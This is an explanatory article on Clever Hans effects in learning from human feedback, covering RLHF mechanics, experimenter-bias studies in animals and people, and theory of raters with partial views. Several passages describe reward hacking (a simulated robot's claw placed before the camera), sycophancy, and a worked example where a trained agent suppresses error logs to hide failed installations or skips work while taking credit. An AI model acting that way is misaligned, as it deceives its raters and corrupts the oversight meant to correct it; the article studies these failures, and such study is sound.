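# Clever Hans effects in learning from human feedback

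## What learning from human feedback is and what counts as a Clever Hans effect

Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out his answers with a forefoot. His owner Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, had taught him for years, rewarding right answers with bread and carrots. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse could not count and instead tapped until the questioner unknowingly jerked his head up slightly.

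In a Clever Hans effect, a learner succeeds by using a cue that its teacher gives unintentionally, and fails without it. The teacher is whoever supplies the reactions, rewards or ratings that train the learner, which may be an animal, a robot or a language model. The intended signal is the feature of the task that the teacher wants the learner's behaviour to depend on (for the horse Hans, the numbers in the question). A cue is anything else that predicts the feedback and that the learner can detect or produce.

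### How people train a machine

In the simplest arrangement, a person watches the learner act and responds immediately. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an early example called TAMER. People scored an agent's actions one by one, the system fitted a model to the scores, and the agent used that model to choose its actions.

People score actions in different ways. The 2021 survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* describes trainers who reward correct actions and ignore wrong ones, trainers who mostly punish, and trainers who give hardly any feedback. Silence after an action can therefore mean "wrong" from one person and "fine" from another, so the algorithm has to make an assumption about which is meant.

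Most later systems require less of the person, who sees two pieces of behaviour, such as two short clips of a robot or two answers to the same question, and picks the better one without having to score either.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains language models using such judgments. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They collect people's comparisons of its answers and fit a second model, the reward model, to predict how a person would score an answer. Then they adjust the first model's policy (its rule for choosing what to say) so that its answers score highly on the reward model. The reward model stands in for the raters because reinforcement learning needs far more judgments than anyone wants to pay people for. By Lambert's count, InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training recipe was standard when ChatGPT came out, used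 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final step.

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score and that the gap between two scores fixes how often a judge prefers one answer to the other. With score a for answer A and score b for answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

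If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73 in 100 raters will choose A. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same result, because only the difference between the scores matters. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the rater's choice. Here the loss is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B.

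The formula has no term for quality. Suppose raters compare pairs of equally accurate answers and pick the longer one 73 times in 100. The best-fitting reward model then scores the longer answer about one point higher, just as it would if they had picked it that often because it was better.

The last step trains the policy to maximise

average reward − β × (KL divergence of the policy from the starting model)

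KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from that of the model before training, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. For a choice between two answers, the best policy multiplies the starting model's odds by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in reward. Suppose a long and a short answer are equally likely at the start and the long one's reward is one point higher. With β at 1, the policy gives the long answer 73% of the time, which matches the raters' split. With β at 0.5 the share is 88%, and with β at 0.1 the odds are about 22,000 to 1. A mild preference among raters can therefore become something the policy does almost every time. This is one reason developers keep the penalty, since the reward is, in Lambert's words, "at best a proxy objective".

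### Three routes by which the teacher misleads

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the collection of feedback with two formulas, x ~ π and y = f(H, x, ε). The policy π produces behaviour x, and the human H returns feedback y, which depends on the person, the behaviour and random noise ε. The researchers acknowledge that this framework differs from reality in several ways, which makes it useful here, because each way a teacher misleads a learner violates a different part of it.

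A live cue interferes with x. The behaviour should come from the policy and the task, but while the learner is still answering, it can detect something about the teacher that gives away the wanted answer. The jerk of the head was a live cue, and an opinion stated in a question to a chatbot can be another. A live cue is possible only where the learner's input includes the teacher, so a simulated robot that receives only a number after each clip cannot pick one up.

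A proxy feature is part of f. It is a surface property of the answer, such as length or a confident tone, that raters reward although nobody asked them to judge it. The error is in the same direction each time, so it does not average out as noise would. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a case from 2017 in which researchers trained a simulated robot to grasp an object by having people compare pairs of video clips. The raters saw the scene from only one angle. The robot learned to hold its claw between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp, and never learned to handle the object. The researchers worked around the problem by adding visual cues that helped raters judge depth.

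An expectation effect changes the rating through H, what the teacher already believes about the learner. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) reports an experiment in which online trainers rated the same action in the same situation after the learner had behaved badly, passably or well. The ratings tended to be positive after bad behaviour, though only slightly so on average, and negative otherwise. This could be sensible teaching, since the trainers may have been praising improvement, but an algorithm that treats each rating as a judgment of the action alone will misread it. The effect is also the opposite of what one would predict if teachers simply saw what they expected to see, since worse earlier behaviour led to better ratings.

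These routes can combine, as in sycophancy, a model's tendency to match a person's stated or implied views at the expense of accuracy. Sycophancy depends on a cue to those views, and raters who reward agreement would strengthen it. Casper and colleagues were unsure how much of it RLHF causes, because models show it before RLHF.

### An accurate reward with the wrong input, and a wrong reward

Hans's rewards were accurate, but he used the wrong input to earn them. According to Pfungst, who reconstructed the lessons without having seen them, the horse at first got a reward for any tapping on command. Once counting began, von Osten fed him only when he stopped at the right number. Von Osten taught with wooden pins, counting balls and spoken numbers, and Hans could have used these to find the right number, but he relied on von Osten's posture instead.

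When raters reward agreement or length, the reward itself is wrong. A learner can then attend to every relevant part of the task, earn the highest score, and still behave in a way its teacher did not want.

It is important to distinguish these two faults because fixing one does not fix the other. Stricter marking would not have helped with Hans, because there were no marking errors to correct; someone had to hide the questioner from him. Hiding the raters from a chatbot, in turn, does not remove a preference for long answers that the reward model has already learned.

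| Route | Is the reward correct? | What does the learner exploit? | If the teacher is absent | If the teacher is mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live cue | Yes, while the teacher knows the answer | A sign of the wanted answer, available while it responds | Performance collapses | The learner gives the teacher's wrong answer |
| Proxy feature | No | A surface property that raters favour | The habit stays, since it is part of the policy | Training reinforces the error |
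| Expectation effect on the rating | No | Often nothing: the score shifts with the teacher's belief | Whatever the skewed scores taught stays | The same behaviour earns a different score |

The "yes" in the first row holds only if the teacher knows the right answer, because a live cue leads the learner to whatever answer the teacher expects. If von Osten had got a sum wrong, Hans would have tapped the wrong number and received a carrot for it.

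Strictly, the term "Clever Hans effect" applies only to the live cue, because only in that case does success disappear when the teacher is absent. The other two routes belong with it because they also carry unintended information from the teacher, but through the marks.

### Shortcut learning and reward hacking

Machine-learning researchers have established names for both faults. In shortcut learning, a model uses a feature that works on the training data but fails elsewhere. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, describes a task as a mapping from input features to a target, where only some of the features are relevant to solving the task as intended. It defines a correlation between any other feature and the target as spurious, and a model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on such a correlation.

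The survey's running example is a model that sorts photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. It learns to rely on water in the background and then misclassifies a landbird photographed in front of a lake. The labels in that example are all correct, just as Hans got his carrots for correct answers. Some spurious correlations exist in the world (waterbirds do live near water), while others come from how the data were collected, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. Von Osten's head jerk is of the second kind, because head movements accompany sums only in lessons like his.

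*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* treats Clever Hans behaviour as simply another word for shortcuts. That seems right about the structure, but it hides a difference. The lake in the photograph is a fixed feature of the picture and stops helping as soon as the birds move. A teacher's cue follows the teacher's knowledge, so it goes on working for new questions of any kind as long as somebody present knows the answer. Hans even appeared to understand French. New questions from the same teacher will therefore never expose a live cue, however many there are. (The survey also has Hans reading facial expressions. Pfungst found that a questioner could turn his back, since the signal was a movement of the head.)

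Reward hacking is scoring well without doing the task, as the robot did by placing its claw in front of the camera. Casper and colleagues explain that a reward model learns from human approval and has no access to what is actually good, so a policy can exploit any difference between the two. They count the robot's trick among the tractable problems, presumably because better views of the scene would fix it. They consider it a fundamental problem that people can be misled, for instance by a confident tone, because no improvement within RLHF would fully remove it. They also say that human feedback reduces reward hacking compared with hand-written reward functions, which tend to leave cruder loopholes.

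The definition of reward hacking, taken loosely, also covers Hans, who collected rewards without doing arithmetic. The two cases differ in how an outsider could detect the problem. The claw was already failing at its task during training, and a second camera would have shown this. Hans's rewarded answers were correct, so checking them could not have exposed him, and the investigators had to change the conditions under which he answered.

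### The basic test

The test for a live cue compares how the learner performs normally, when the teacher knows the answer and the learner can read the teacher, with how it performs when one of these conditions is missing. Pfungst tested both cases. In what he called tests without knowledge, nobody present knew the right answer. In others, the questioner knew it but large blinders kept the horse from seeing him. Hans usually failed both. His failures when nobody knew the answer showed that it had been coming from somebody in the room, and his failures with the blinders on showed that he had been picking it up by sight.

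For a test to be fair, no one present can know the answer when the cue is blocked, because a bystander can leak it as well as the questioner can. The problems must be comparable with and without the cue, so that difficulty cannot explain a drop in performance, and blocking the cue must not disturb the learner in some other way. Answers must also be scored against the facts, because if they are scored by the teacher's own rating, following a cue to please the teacher will look like skill.

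For a language model, the usual equivalent is to ask the same question with no user opinion, with a correct one, and with a mistaken one. A model that follows the mistaken opinion is clearly using the cue, but it may still answer correctly when the user gives no opinion. Only the version without an opinion can distinguish such a model from one that, like Hans, cannot answer without the cue.

The basic test, hiding the rater, is unlikely to detect a wrong reward. A policy that has learned to write long answers writes them whether or not a rater is present, so its performance does not drop when the rater is hidden. Researchers instead have to compare the ratings with an independent standard of answer quality, or vary the suspected feature while holding quality fixed.

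Different kinds of evidence on Clever Hans effects can establish different things. The horse is a single case, so it can't show how common the effect is, but it is strong evidence about the mechanism because investigators could switch the effect on and off. Experiments on expectation can show whether a teacher's beliefs alter a learner's results, and by how much under controlled conditions. Theory can prove that certain feedback cannot distinguish two explanations of a learner's success, but not how often this problem arises in real training. When researchers train agents themselves or plant a known cue, they can tell what caused the behaviour, though usually in a much simpler setting than the one that interests them. Measurements of human raters reveal errors in the reward without showing that any model has learned from them. When language models are observed in use, the behaviour is plain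 to see, but its origin in training is open to dispute. Trials of remedies can help identify that origin. If removing a suspected cue or correcting a rating changes the behaviour, and nothing else has changed, the suspicion was probably right.

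## Experiments on how a teacher's expectations affect animals and people

Pfungst explained the behavior of one horse. Later researchers tested whether teachers in general pass their beliefs on to the animals or people they teach. They gave people a false belief about an animal or a pupil and checked whether the results matched that belief.

A teacher's expectations can affect results in two ways. They can change how the teacher acts, so that the learner behaves differently, as Hans did. They can also lead the teacher to score unchanged behavior more kindly or more harshly. Both count as expectation effects, and the scores alone don't show which one occurred. Telling them apart requires a scorer who does not share the teacher's expectations, and some of the best-known experiments did not have one.

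### Rats and schoolchildren

For *The Effect of Experimenter Bias on the Performance of the Albino Rat* (1963), the psychologists Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode gave twelve students five rats each. They told half the students that their rats had been bred to be good at mazes, and the other half that theirs had been bred to be bad at them. In fact, they had divided ordinary laboratory rats at random. Each rat ran a T-shaped maze ten times a day for five days and earned a reward for turning into the dark grey arm instead of the white one. The supposedly bright rats chose the correct arm more often and ran faster. They refused to leave the starting point on 11% of runs, compared with 29% for the supposedly dull ones.

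The students timed the rats and recorded the results themselves, so some of the gap may come from scoring errors. A student who stopped the watch a little late for a "dull" rat would have recorded too slow a time. But it is harder to misjudge a rat that won't move, and the students with "bright" rats reported handling them more, and more gently, which could well make a rat readier to run. Probably both scoring and handling contributed, but there is no way to tell from this design how much each did.

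Rosenthal and Fode got a similar result with people. Experimenters showed volunteers photographs of strangers and asked how successful each one looked, on a scale from −10 to 10. Experimenters who expected high ratings got higher ones than those who expected low ratings. The volunteers chose the numbers themselves, which leaves less room for biased scoring by the experimenters.

Rosenthal then tested the idea in a Californian elementary school with its principal, Lenore Jacobson. For *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968), they gave the pupils an intelligence test and told the teachers that it identified children who were about to make a sudden advance. They named about one child in five, chosen at random. Eight months later, the named children had gained an average of 12.2 IQ points and their classmates 8.4. Nearly all of the difference came from the two youngest grades, where the named children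 gained about 15 and 10 points more than their classmates.

Critics attacked the study. Robert Thorndike, a specialist in educational testing, objected in a 1968 review that the test did not work for children so young, because it had given one first-grade class an average reasoning IQ of 31. Richard Snow later pointed out that five children had implausible gains, including one from 17 to 110, and that the advantage disappeared without them.

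Stephen Raudenbush pooled 18 experiments of this type in 1984 and found an average effect of about 0.11 standard deviations, which is less than two IQ points. The effect was larger when teachers had known their pupils for two weeks or less before the researchers planted the belief, and close to zero when they had known them longer. Presumably a teacher with her own evidence about a child gives little weight to a stranger's test. The effect on pupils therefore seems to be real but small, and far below the 15 points that made the book famous.

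### Detection dogs whose handlers expected a find

Police dogs resemble Hans more than schoolchildren do, because they work beside the person who trains and rewards them. Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer (2011), in *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*, tested 18 handler-dog teams certified to detect drugs, explosives or both. The dogs signal a find with an alert, usually by sitting or barking, and the handler then calls out the alert.

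The researchers told the handlers that each of four rooms in a church might contain up to three target scents, and that in two of the rooms a sheet of red paper marked a scent's location. No room contained drugs or explosives, so every alert was false. In two rooms the researchers also hid sausages and a tennis ball, to see whether a dog's own interest would lead to alerts as readily as a handler's belief. Neither the handlers nor the observers who wrote down the alerts knew how the rooms differed.

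Each team searched each room twice, which made 144 searches. Handlers called at least one alert in 123 of them, and 225 in all.

| Room | False alerts | Alerts at the paper or the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 57 | none to count |
| Red paper | 57 | 32 |
| Hidden sausages and ball | 56 | 18 |
| Hidden sausages and ball, marked with red paper | 55 | 29 |

The paper changed where the alerts occurred but not how many there were. UC Davis (2011), the researchers' university, announced that false alerts came "particularly when the handler believed that there was scent present", but the totals do not support this. One count does support it. Of the 21 searches without any alert, 15 took place in rooms without paper and 6 in rooms with it, a difference that is only just statistically significant. Each condition had its own room, however, so differences between the rooms could also explain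 this result.

Lit and colleagues took the number of false alerts as confirmation that handlers' beliefs matter. This is weak evidence, because no handler searched a room that he believed to be empty, so nobody knows how many false alerts these teams would have produced without that belief. The clustering of the alerts is much better evidence, because more than half of those in the marked rooms fell on the sheet of red paper, which means nothing to a dog.

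In *Cueing and Probable Cause*, Ensminger and Papet (2011) suggested that the dogs may have smelled something real. To keep up the deception, the experimenter had carried sealed bags of marijuana and gunpowder into the rooms each morning. The gunpowder weighed about 170 grams, while many trainers use between one and ten, and the experiment had no comparison room that the bags had never entered. Papet has a stake in this because he trains and tests dog teams professionally, but the objection is reasonable. Scent from the bags might explain some of the scattered alerts, but not why alerts clustered at the paper, which the experimenter kept in a separate case.

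They also doubted that the set-up resembled police work. An officer who knows from surveillance that a car contains marijuana is in the same position as Lit's handlers, but most roadside searches start from a hunch, which creates a weaker expectation. Even so, they wanted every training programme to include searches with nothing to find, because a dog that alerts in response to its handler's hunch adds no evidence for it.

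The dogs may have responded to their handlers, or the handlers may have called alerts that the dogs never gave. Lit and colleagues favoured the first explanation. Three handlers admitted that they had openly prompted their dogs at the paper. Handlers willing to invent alerts would have had little need to do this, although deliberate prompting does not count as a Clever Hans effect. The observers, who knew detection dogs well, were visibly surprised to learn that the rooms had been empty. But they had recorded only the alerts that handlers called, they shared the handlers' false belief, and nobody had filmed the searches. Lit called for a repetition with video.

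In *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*, DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020) filmed 20 professional dog-handler teams and 39 that compete in scent detection as a sport. Each team searched three areas. The first two contained one target each, and the third was empty. The researchers told half the handlers that there were exactly two targets and one empty area, and did not tell the other half how many targets there were.

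In the blank area, 40% of the professional teams and 51% of the sport teams produced a false alert, and the handlers' knowledge made no detectable difference to these rates. However, sport handlers without the information searched for 69 seconds longer than those who had it, and their dogs looked back at them about three times as often. Eight sport handlers had found both targets and so should have known that the last area was empty, but two of them still called an alert there.

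This result contradicts the church study less than it appears to. When DeChant and colleagues asked the handlers afterwards whether they had expected a target in the last area, the two groups gave similar answers, so the instructions may not have created the difference in belief that the experiment needed. Being unsure also creates a weaker expectation than being told that a sheet of paper marks the spot. The result does weaken the argument from the total of 225, because it shows that false alerts are common even among teams that nobody has deceived.

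### Dogs that ignored what their owners believed

In *Do Owners Have a Clever Hans Effect on Dogs?*, Schmidjell, Range and colleagues (2012) used a simpler task. A dog sits in front of its owner, an experimenter points briefly at one of two flowerpots, and the owner lets the dog go. Researchers use this test to study how well dogs understand people, and some had worried that owners were helping the dogs choose. In one earlier study, the experimenters threw out almost a fifth of their trials because an owner or experimenter hadn't followed the procedure.

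In their first experiment, the team divided 69 dogs into four groups and gave each dog 20 trials. Both pots always contained food, but the owners thought only one did.

- In one group the owners wore blindfolds and earphones.
- In another they believed that the food was where the experimenter pointed.
- In a third they believed that it was in the other pot, and that the test was about smell.
- In the last group the experimenter did not point at all, but told the owner which pot to believe in.

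The instructions in every group were to leave the choice to the dog.

Dogs followed the pointing more often than chance in all three groups that saw it. The owner's belief made no difference, even when it contradicted the gesture. Without pointing, the dogs chose at random, and none of the 17 reliably picked the pot its owner believed held the food. The misled owners clearly held the false belief, because they reported afterwards that their dogs had done badly. This makes the negative result more convincing than the one from the blank search area.

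In a second experiment, with 31 dogs, owners were allowed to direct their dogs to a pot by voice and gesture. They succeeded, though less well when the experimenter had just pointed to the other pot. So these dogs could follow their owners' directions, and either the owners gave no unintentional cues or the dogs did not use them. *Owners fail to influence the choices of dogs* (Hegedüs, Bálint and colleagues, 2013), from Péter Pongrácz's group, reached the same negative conclusion with another two-choice pointing task.

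Several differences could explain why the handlers' beliefs affected the results in the church but the owners' beliefs did not in the laboratory. The owners sat behind their dogs, where a glance or a nod is hard to see, while a handler moves around the room with the dog. The researchers also told the owners not to help and excluded those who openly did. The rewards differed too. Trainers first teach a detection dog to alert by prompting it, so the dog has been rewarded for following its handler since its first lessons. Hans had likewise received carrots for years for following his questioners' cues. A pet dog in the pointing test got food from either pot, so it had nothing to gain by watching its owner during the 20 trials.

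The church study's results could also reflect how people judged the dogs' behavior, because the people with the false belief decided what counted as an alert. In the laboratory, the researchers coded which pot the dog went to and confirmed it on video.

### When only the score changes

Lit and colleagues thought it unlikely that handlers had invented alerts, because an alert is "an obvious and discrete behavior". But handlers in *Insights from the field*, a study of handlers' views on training and testing, said that a dog's response can be subtle or ambiguous and that they have to judge it from experience with that dog. Ensminger and Papet describe a Nebraska case in which a trooper testified that his dog had alerted by sniffing more intensely, a sign he said perhaps only he would recognise. The dog was trained to scratch at the source of a scent but had not done so, and the court threw out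 the evidence.

Medical researchers have measured this kind of bias directly in clinical trials where two people assess the same patients, one who knows who received the treatment and one who is "blinded", meaning they don't know. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, collected 21 such trials. Assessors who knew the treatment exaggerated its benefit, measured as an odds ratio, by 36% on average. If blinded assessors found that a treatment multiplied the odds of a bad outcome by 0.80, the average bias would change that to 0.80 × 0.64, or about 0.51, making a modest benefit look like a halving of the odds. The two assessors agreed about most patients, and different verdicts on a few were enough to produce the bias. In a later analysis of outcomes measured on scales, such as the severity of a symptom, the same group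 found an exaggeration of 68%.

These figures are probably on the high side. Helene Moustgaard and colleagues (2020) compared over a thousand trials with and without blinding and found no average difference between blinded and unblinded assessors. But they mostly compared different trials with different patients, which can hide a bias that appears when two people assess the same patient.

Biologists' expectations can also affect their results. Ellen van Wilgenburg and Mark Elgar (2013) reviewed 79 studies of whether ants recognise their nestmates, a field where researchers expect ants to attack strangers but not nestmates. About three quarters of the blinded studies reported some aggression between nestmates, compared with only about a fifth of the unblinded ones. Frank Tuyttens and colleagues (2014) showed students the same recordings of farm animals with different background information.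 The students' scores shifted towards what they had been told, even though the recorded animals could not have responded to them.

### Subjects who work out what is wanted

The psychiatrist Martin Orne argued in *On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment* (1962) that volunteers want to be good subjects and search for clues to what the experimenter hopes to find. He called the sum of these clues the experiment's demand characteristics. They include the instructions, the experimenter's manner, campus rumours and the equipment in the room.

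Orne had noticed how cooperative volunteers are when he was looking for a task so pointless that people would refuse to continue. He gave them thousands of sums and, when they didn't stop, told them to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and start the next. They continued for hours, and said afterwards that they had thought it was a test of something like endurance.

He and Karl Scheibe then showed that the clues alone could lead subjects to produce a specific result. In 1964 they told one group of volunteers that they were in a sensory deprivation study, had them sign an alarming release form, and pointed out a panic button. They told a second group that they were there only for comparison. Both groups sat in the same ordinary room without sensory deprivation, but the first group showed more of the symptoms that people associate with it.

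Hans only had to link a movement with a carrot, without knowing what von Osten wanted, whereas Orne's subjects acted on a guess about the purpose of the experiment. This makes demand characteristics harder to remove than cues from someone in the room, because the clues can come from the wording or the furniture and remain when the experimenter leaves. Orne suggested describing the procedure to people who would not take part and asking how they thought a subject should behave. If they can predict the result, the real subjects could have predicted it too.

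### From these teachers to the teachers of machines

Biased scoring carries over to machines most easily, because it happens entirely in the person and the learner does not need to perceive anything. It requires only a person with a belief and behaviour ambiguous enough to score either way. The size of the bias is uncertain, because doctors usually hope that a treatment works, while a rater comparing two anonymous answers may have no expectation to apply. Its direction is also uncertain, since the online trainers described earlier were kinder after bad behaviour.

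A teacher's belief can change what a machine does only if a live cue reaches the machine. Even then, the laboratory experiments with dogs suggest that we shouldn't assume a learner uses every cue available to it.

None of these experiments used the biased score as the learner's main reward over a long course of training. The rats' reward depended on which arm of the maze they chose, regardless of what the student thought of them, and the pet dogs ate from whichever pot they chose. In learning from human feedback, the score is the reward, and the learner may receive it many thousands of times. A bias too small to matter in a classroom could grow or disappear during such training, and these experiments cannot show which.

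## Theory: why reward attaches to the cue and what feedback cannot tell apart

Mathematical models can show, under given assumptions, what training does with a small bias in the feedback. They can also show that some kinds of feedback cannot determine what the learner has learned, no matter how much the teacher gives. Their weakness is that their assumptions describe something much simpler than a horse or a language model.

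### A learner with two inputs

A small example shows how correct rewards can teach the wrong thing. At each tap, a learner has to stop or continue. Let y be the right choice, +1 for stop and −1 for continue, with both equally common. The learner has two inputs, each also +1 or −1. One is a cue c, such as the questioner's head movement. The other is the intended signal s, such as the learner's own unreliable count, which matches y 60% of the time. Given y, the two inputs are independent, so an error in one does not change the chance of an error in the other.

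The learner predicts y as w_c·c + w_s·s. It chooses the weights w_c and w_s by least squares, minimising the average squared difference between its prediction and y.

For inputs of this kind, the average product of two of them measures how well they agree. The product of s and y is +1 on 60% of trials and −1 on the other 40%, which averages 0.2. Let r be the same average for c and y, so that r is 1 for a perfect cue and 0 for a random one. Because c and s are related only through y, their product averages 0.2r. Setting the derivatives of the average squared error to zero gives two equations:

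w_c + 0.2r·w_s = r

0.2r·w_c + w_s = 0.2

Their solution is:

w_c = 0.96r / (1 − 0.04r²)

w_s = 0.2(1 − r²) / (1 − 0.04r²)

| The cue | Matches y | r | Weight on cue | Weight on intended signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Nearly perfect | 98% | 0.96 | 0.957 | 0.016 |
| Nearly perfect, but random on half the trials | 74% | 0.48 | 0.465 | 0.155 |
| Always random | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

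The factor 1 − r² in the second solution is the share of the variation in y that the cue leaves unexplained. With a perfect cue that share is zero, so the intended signal gets no weight, even though it is still just as informative. Every label in this example is correct. If Pfungst reconstructed the lessons accurately, Hans's case belongs in the first row.

The third row shows partial blinding, in which somebody hides the questioner on half the trials and the learner gets a random value in place of the cue. This cuts the weight on the cue by about half, but if the learner stops when its prediction is positive and continues when it is negative, it still follows the cue on every trial. The cue's weight of 0.465 outweighs the signal's 0.155 whenever the two disagree. The learner would follow the intended signal only if the cue matched y less often than the signal does, in this case less than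 60% of the time. To get there, the teacher would have to randomise the cue on about 79% of trials.

Among other important simplifications, the linear model gives the learner one pair of weights for all trials. A more flexible learner might notice when the questioner is behind a screen and keep a separate rule for those trials. It would then put the full 0.2 on the intended signal when the questioner was behind the screen, and return to weights of 0.957 and 0.016 when the questioner was in view. Such a learner would pass a test without knowledge but still rely on the cue as heavily as before whenever the cue was available.

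The model also fixes the intended signal's match at 60%, whereas a real learner may get better at counting with practice. If practice on the blinded half of the trials raised the match to 90%, the weights in the third row would become about 0.20 on the cue and 0.72 on the signal, and the learner's answer would follow the signal when the two conflict. Partial blinding is therefore a poor remedy for a learner that can barely do the task, but it may work well if the learner could do the task and had no reason to try.

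If both inputs always match y, the two equations become the same, w_c + w_s = 1. Any split of weight between the cue and the signal then fits the data perfectly, and more data of the same kind will not change that. Which input the learner uses depends on something other than the feedback, such as which one is easier to read.

### Raters who see only part of the work

The two-input learner had a correct target, but raters often don't supply one. A common reason is that they see only part of what an agent did. For example, a person who asks a chatbot to look something up sees the answer but not the web pages it was based on. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what RLHF learns from such raters.

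Their model of the rater extends the Bradley-Terry formula for paired comparisons. Let G be the true return, meaning the total reward for everything the agent did. The rater sees only an observation o, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what may have happened. He then compares two observations by the average return he expects from each:

P(o preferred to o′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(E[G | o] − E[G | o′])))

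E[G | o] is the average of G over possible events, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is after seeing o. The constant k is larger for a more consistent rater.

Standard RLHF treats these choices as judgments of the work itself. Given unlimited comparisons, it recovers the return as it appears to the rater, which Lang and colleagues call G_obs. It then selects the policy with the highest average G_obs (J_obs), when it should select the one with the highest average true return (J).

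They measure the difference with two quantities. The overestimation error is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero. Averaging each over everything a policy does gives two definitions, both relative to some reference policy:

- **Deceptive inflation**: the policy has a higher overestimation error than the reference and a higher J_obs.
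- **Overjustification**: the policy has a lower underestimation error than the reference and a lower J.

Lang and colleagues compare overjustification, the less familiar of the two, to a doctoral student spending a whole weekly meeting proving how hard he worked. The supervisor is better informed, but the student is worse off because the meeting leaves no time to plan the next week.

#### The software installation

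In their main example, an agent installs a graphics driver, which earns 1 point. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on graphics cards. Success earns 10 more points, and failure loses 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, so that a failed installation doesn't appear in the log. The rater dislikes this, so a hidden failure loses 1 more point.

Suppose that half of all attempts succeed and that, when the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater thinks it equally likely that the agent never tried and that it failed and hid the error. The true return is 1 if the agent never tried and 1 − 6 = −5 if it hid a failure, so the rater expects a return of −2 from such a log. An openly reported failure has a return of 1 − 5 = −4. The rater therefore prefers a hidden failure to a reported one, even though the hidden failure is the worst outcome.

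| After installing the driver, the agent | True average (J) | Average as the rater sees it (J_obs) |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Tries CUDA and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and suppresses errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |

RLHF selects the last policy, which makes its return look 1.5 points higher than it is, even though the rater already thinks a hidden failure is 50% likely. In this example, the rater would have to be more than 5/6 (about 83%) sure of a hidden failure before suppressing errors stopped being advantageous.

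Greater suspicion causes a different problem. Suppose only one attempt in ten succeeds, so the agent should stop after the driver, and the rater is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. Stopping is worth 1 point, but because it leaves a silent log, the rater values it at −4.4. Trying openly is worth −2.5 on average, and the rater values it correctly. RLHF therefore teaches the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because the error message shows that the agent isn't hiding a failure. This behavior, called overjustification, lowers the agent's true average score by 3.5 points.

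No intermediate level of suspicion would fix this. If the chance of success is above zero but below one in three, stopping never has the highest J_obs, whatever the rater believes. Stopping always leaves a silent log, while trying with errors suppressed leaves either the same log or a visible success, so trying always looks better.

In a second example, an agent is asked to install NumPy, a Python library that normally installs without printing a message. If the rater is 90% sure that silence means success, the agent learns to skip the installation and still get credit for it. If the rater is only 10% sure, the agent learns to turn on verbose logging, which the rater finds annoying, to prove that it did the work.

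#### The theorem and its conditions

Lang and colleagues prove that a policy that looks best but is not truly best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to any policy that is truly best but does not look best. They assume that each course of events always produces the same observation, that raters choose as in the formula above, and that RLHF has unlimited comparisons.

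The reason takes only a few lines. By definition, G_obs − G equals the overestimation error minus the underestimation error, and averaging over a policy's behaviour gives:

J_obs − J = average overestimation − average underestimation

The best-looking policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so the gap J_obs − J is larger. This gap equals overestimation minus underestimation, so the best-looking policy must have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. More overestimation with a higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and less underestimation with a lower J is overjustification.

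The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions. It doesn't give the size of the loss, and "deceptive" doesn't imply intent. The agent in the example only needs a reward model that scores silent logs above error messages; it doesn't need a concept of a rater. That scoring makes silence a proxy feature, like the robot's claw in front of the camera.

The assumption about the rater is more doubtful than the algebra. Lang and colleagues admit that real people don't calculate expected returns, and they expect practice to be at least as bad as their model, which is plausible but doesn't follow from the proof. They also assume that the rater's beliefs are fixed. A rater who knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly would estimate its average return correctly, so J_obs would equal J. Real raters fall between these two cases, because someone who finds a few hidden failures will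 interpret the next log that shows no errors differently. The paper's computer experiments use a simulated rater and a handful of states, so they confirm the calculations but provide little evidence about people. However, other researchers have found language models misleading real raters after RLHF.

#### What stays ambiguous when the rater's beliefs are known

If developers knew the rater's beliefs exactly, they could correct for his limited view by building those beliefs into the reward model and inferring which true return would explain his choices. Lang and colleagues show that this determines the return up to a constant plus any element of the set ker B ∩ im Γ. Here im Γ contains the changes to the return that some reward function could produce, and ker B contains the changes that leave all of the rater's expectations unchanged. Developers cannot detect a change that belongs to both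 sets from his choices.

The CUDA example has this ambiguity because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the rater considers the two cases equally likely, we can infer only their average reward from his choices, which is 10. A reward of 10 for each case would fit his choices, but so would 0 for a success with errors shown and 20 for a success with errors suppressed. An agent trained on the second pair of rewards would keep hiding its failures. The correction works in the NumPy example, which doesn't have this ambiguity.

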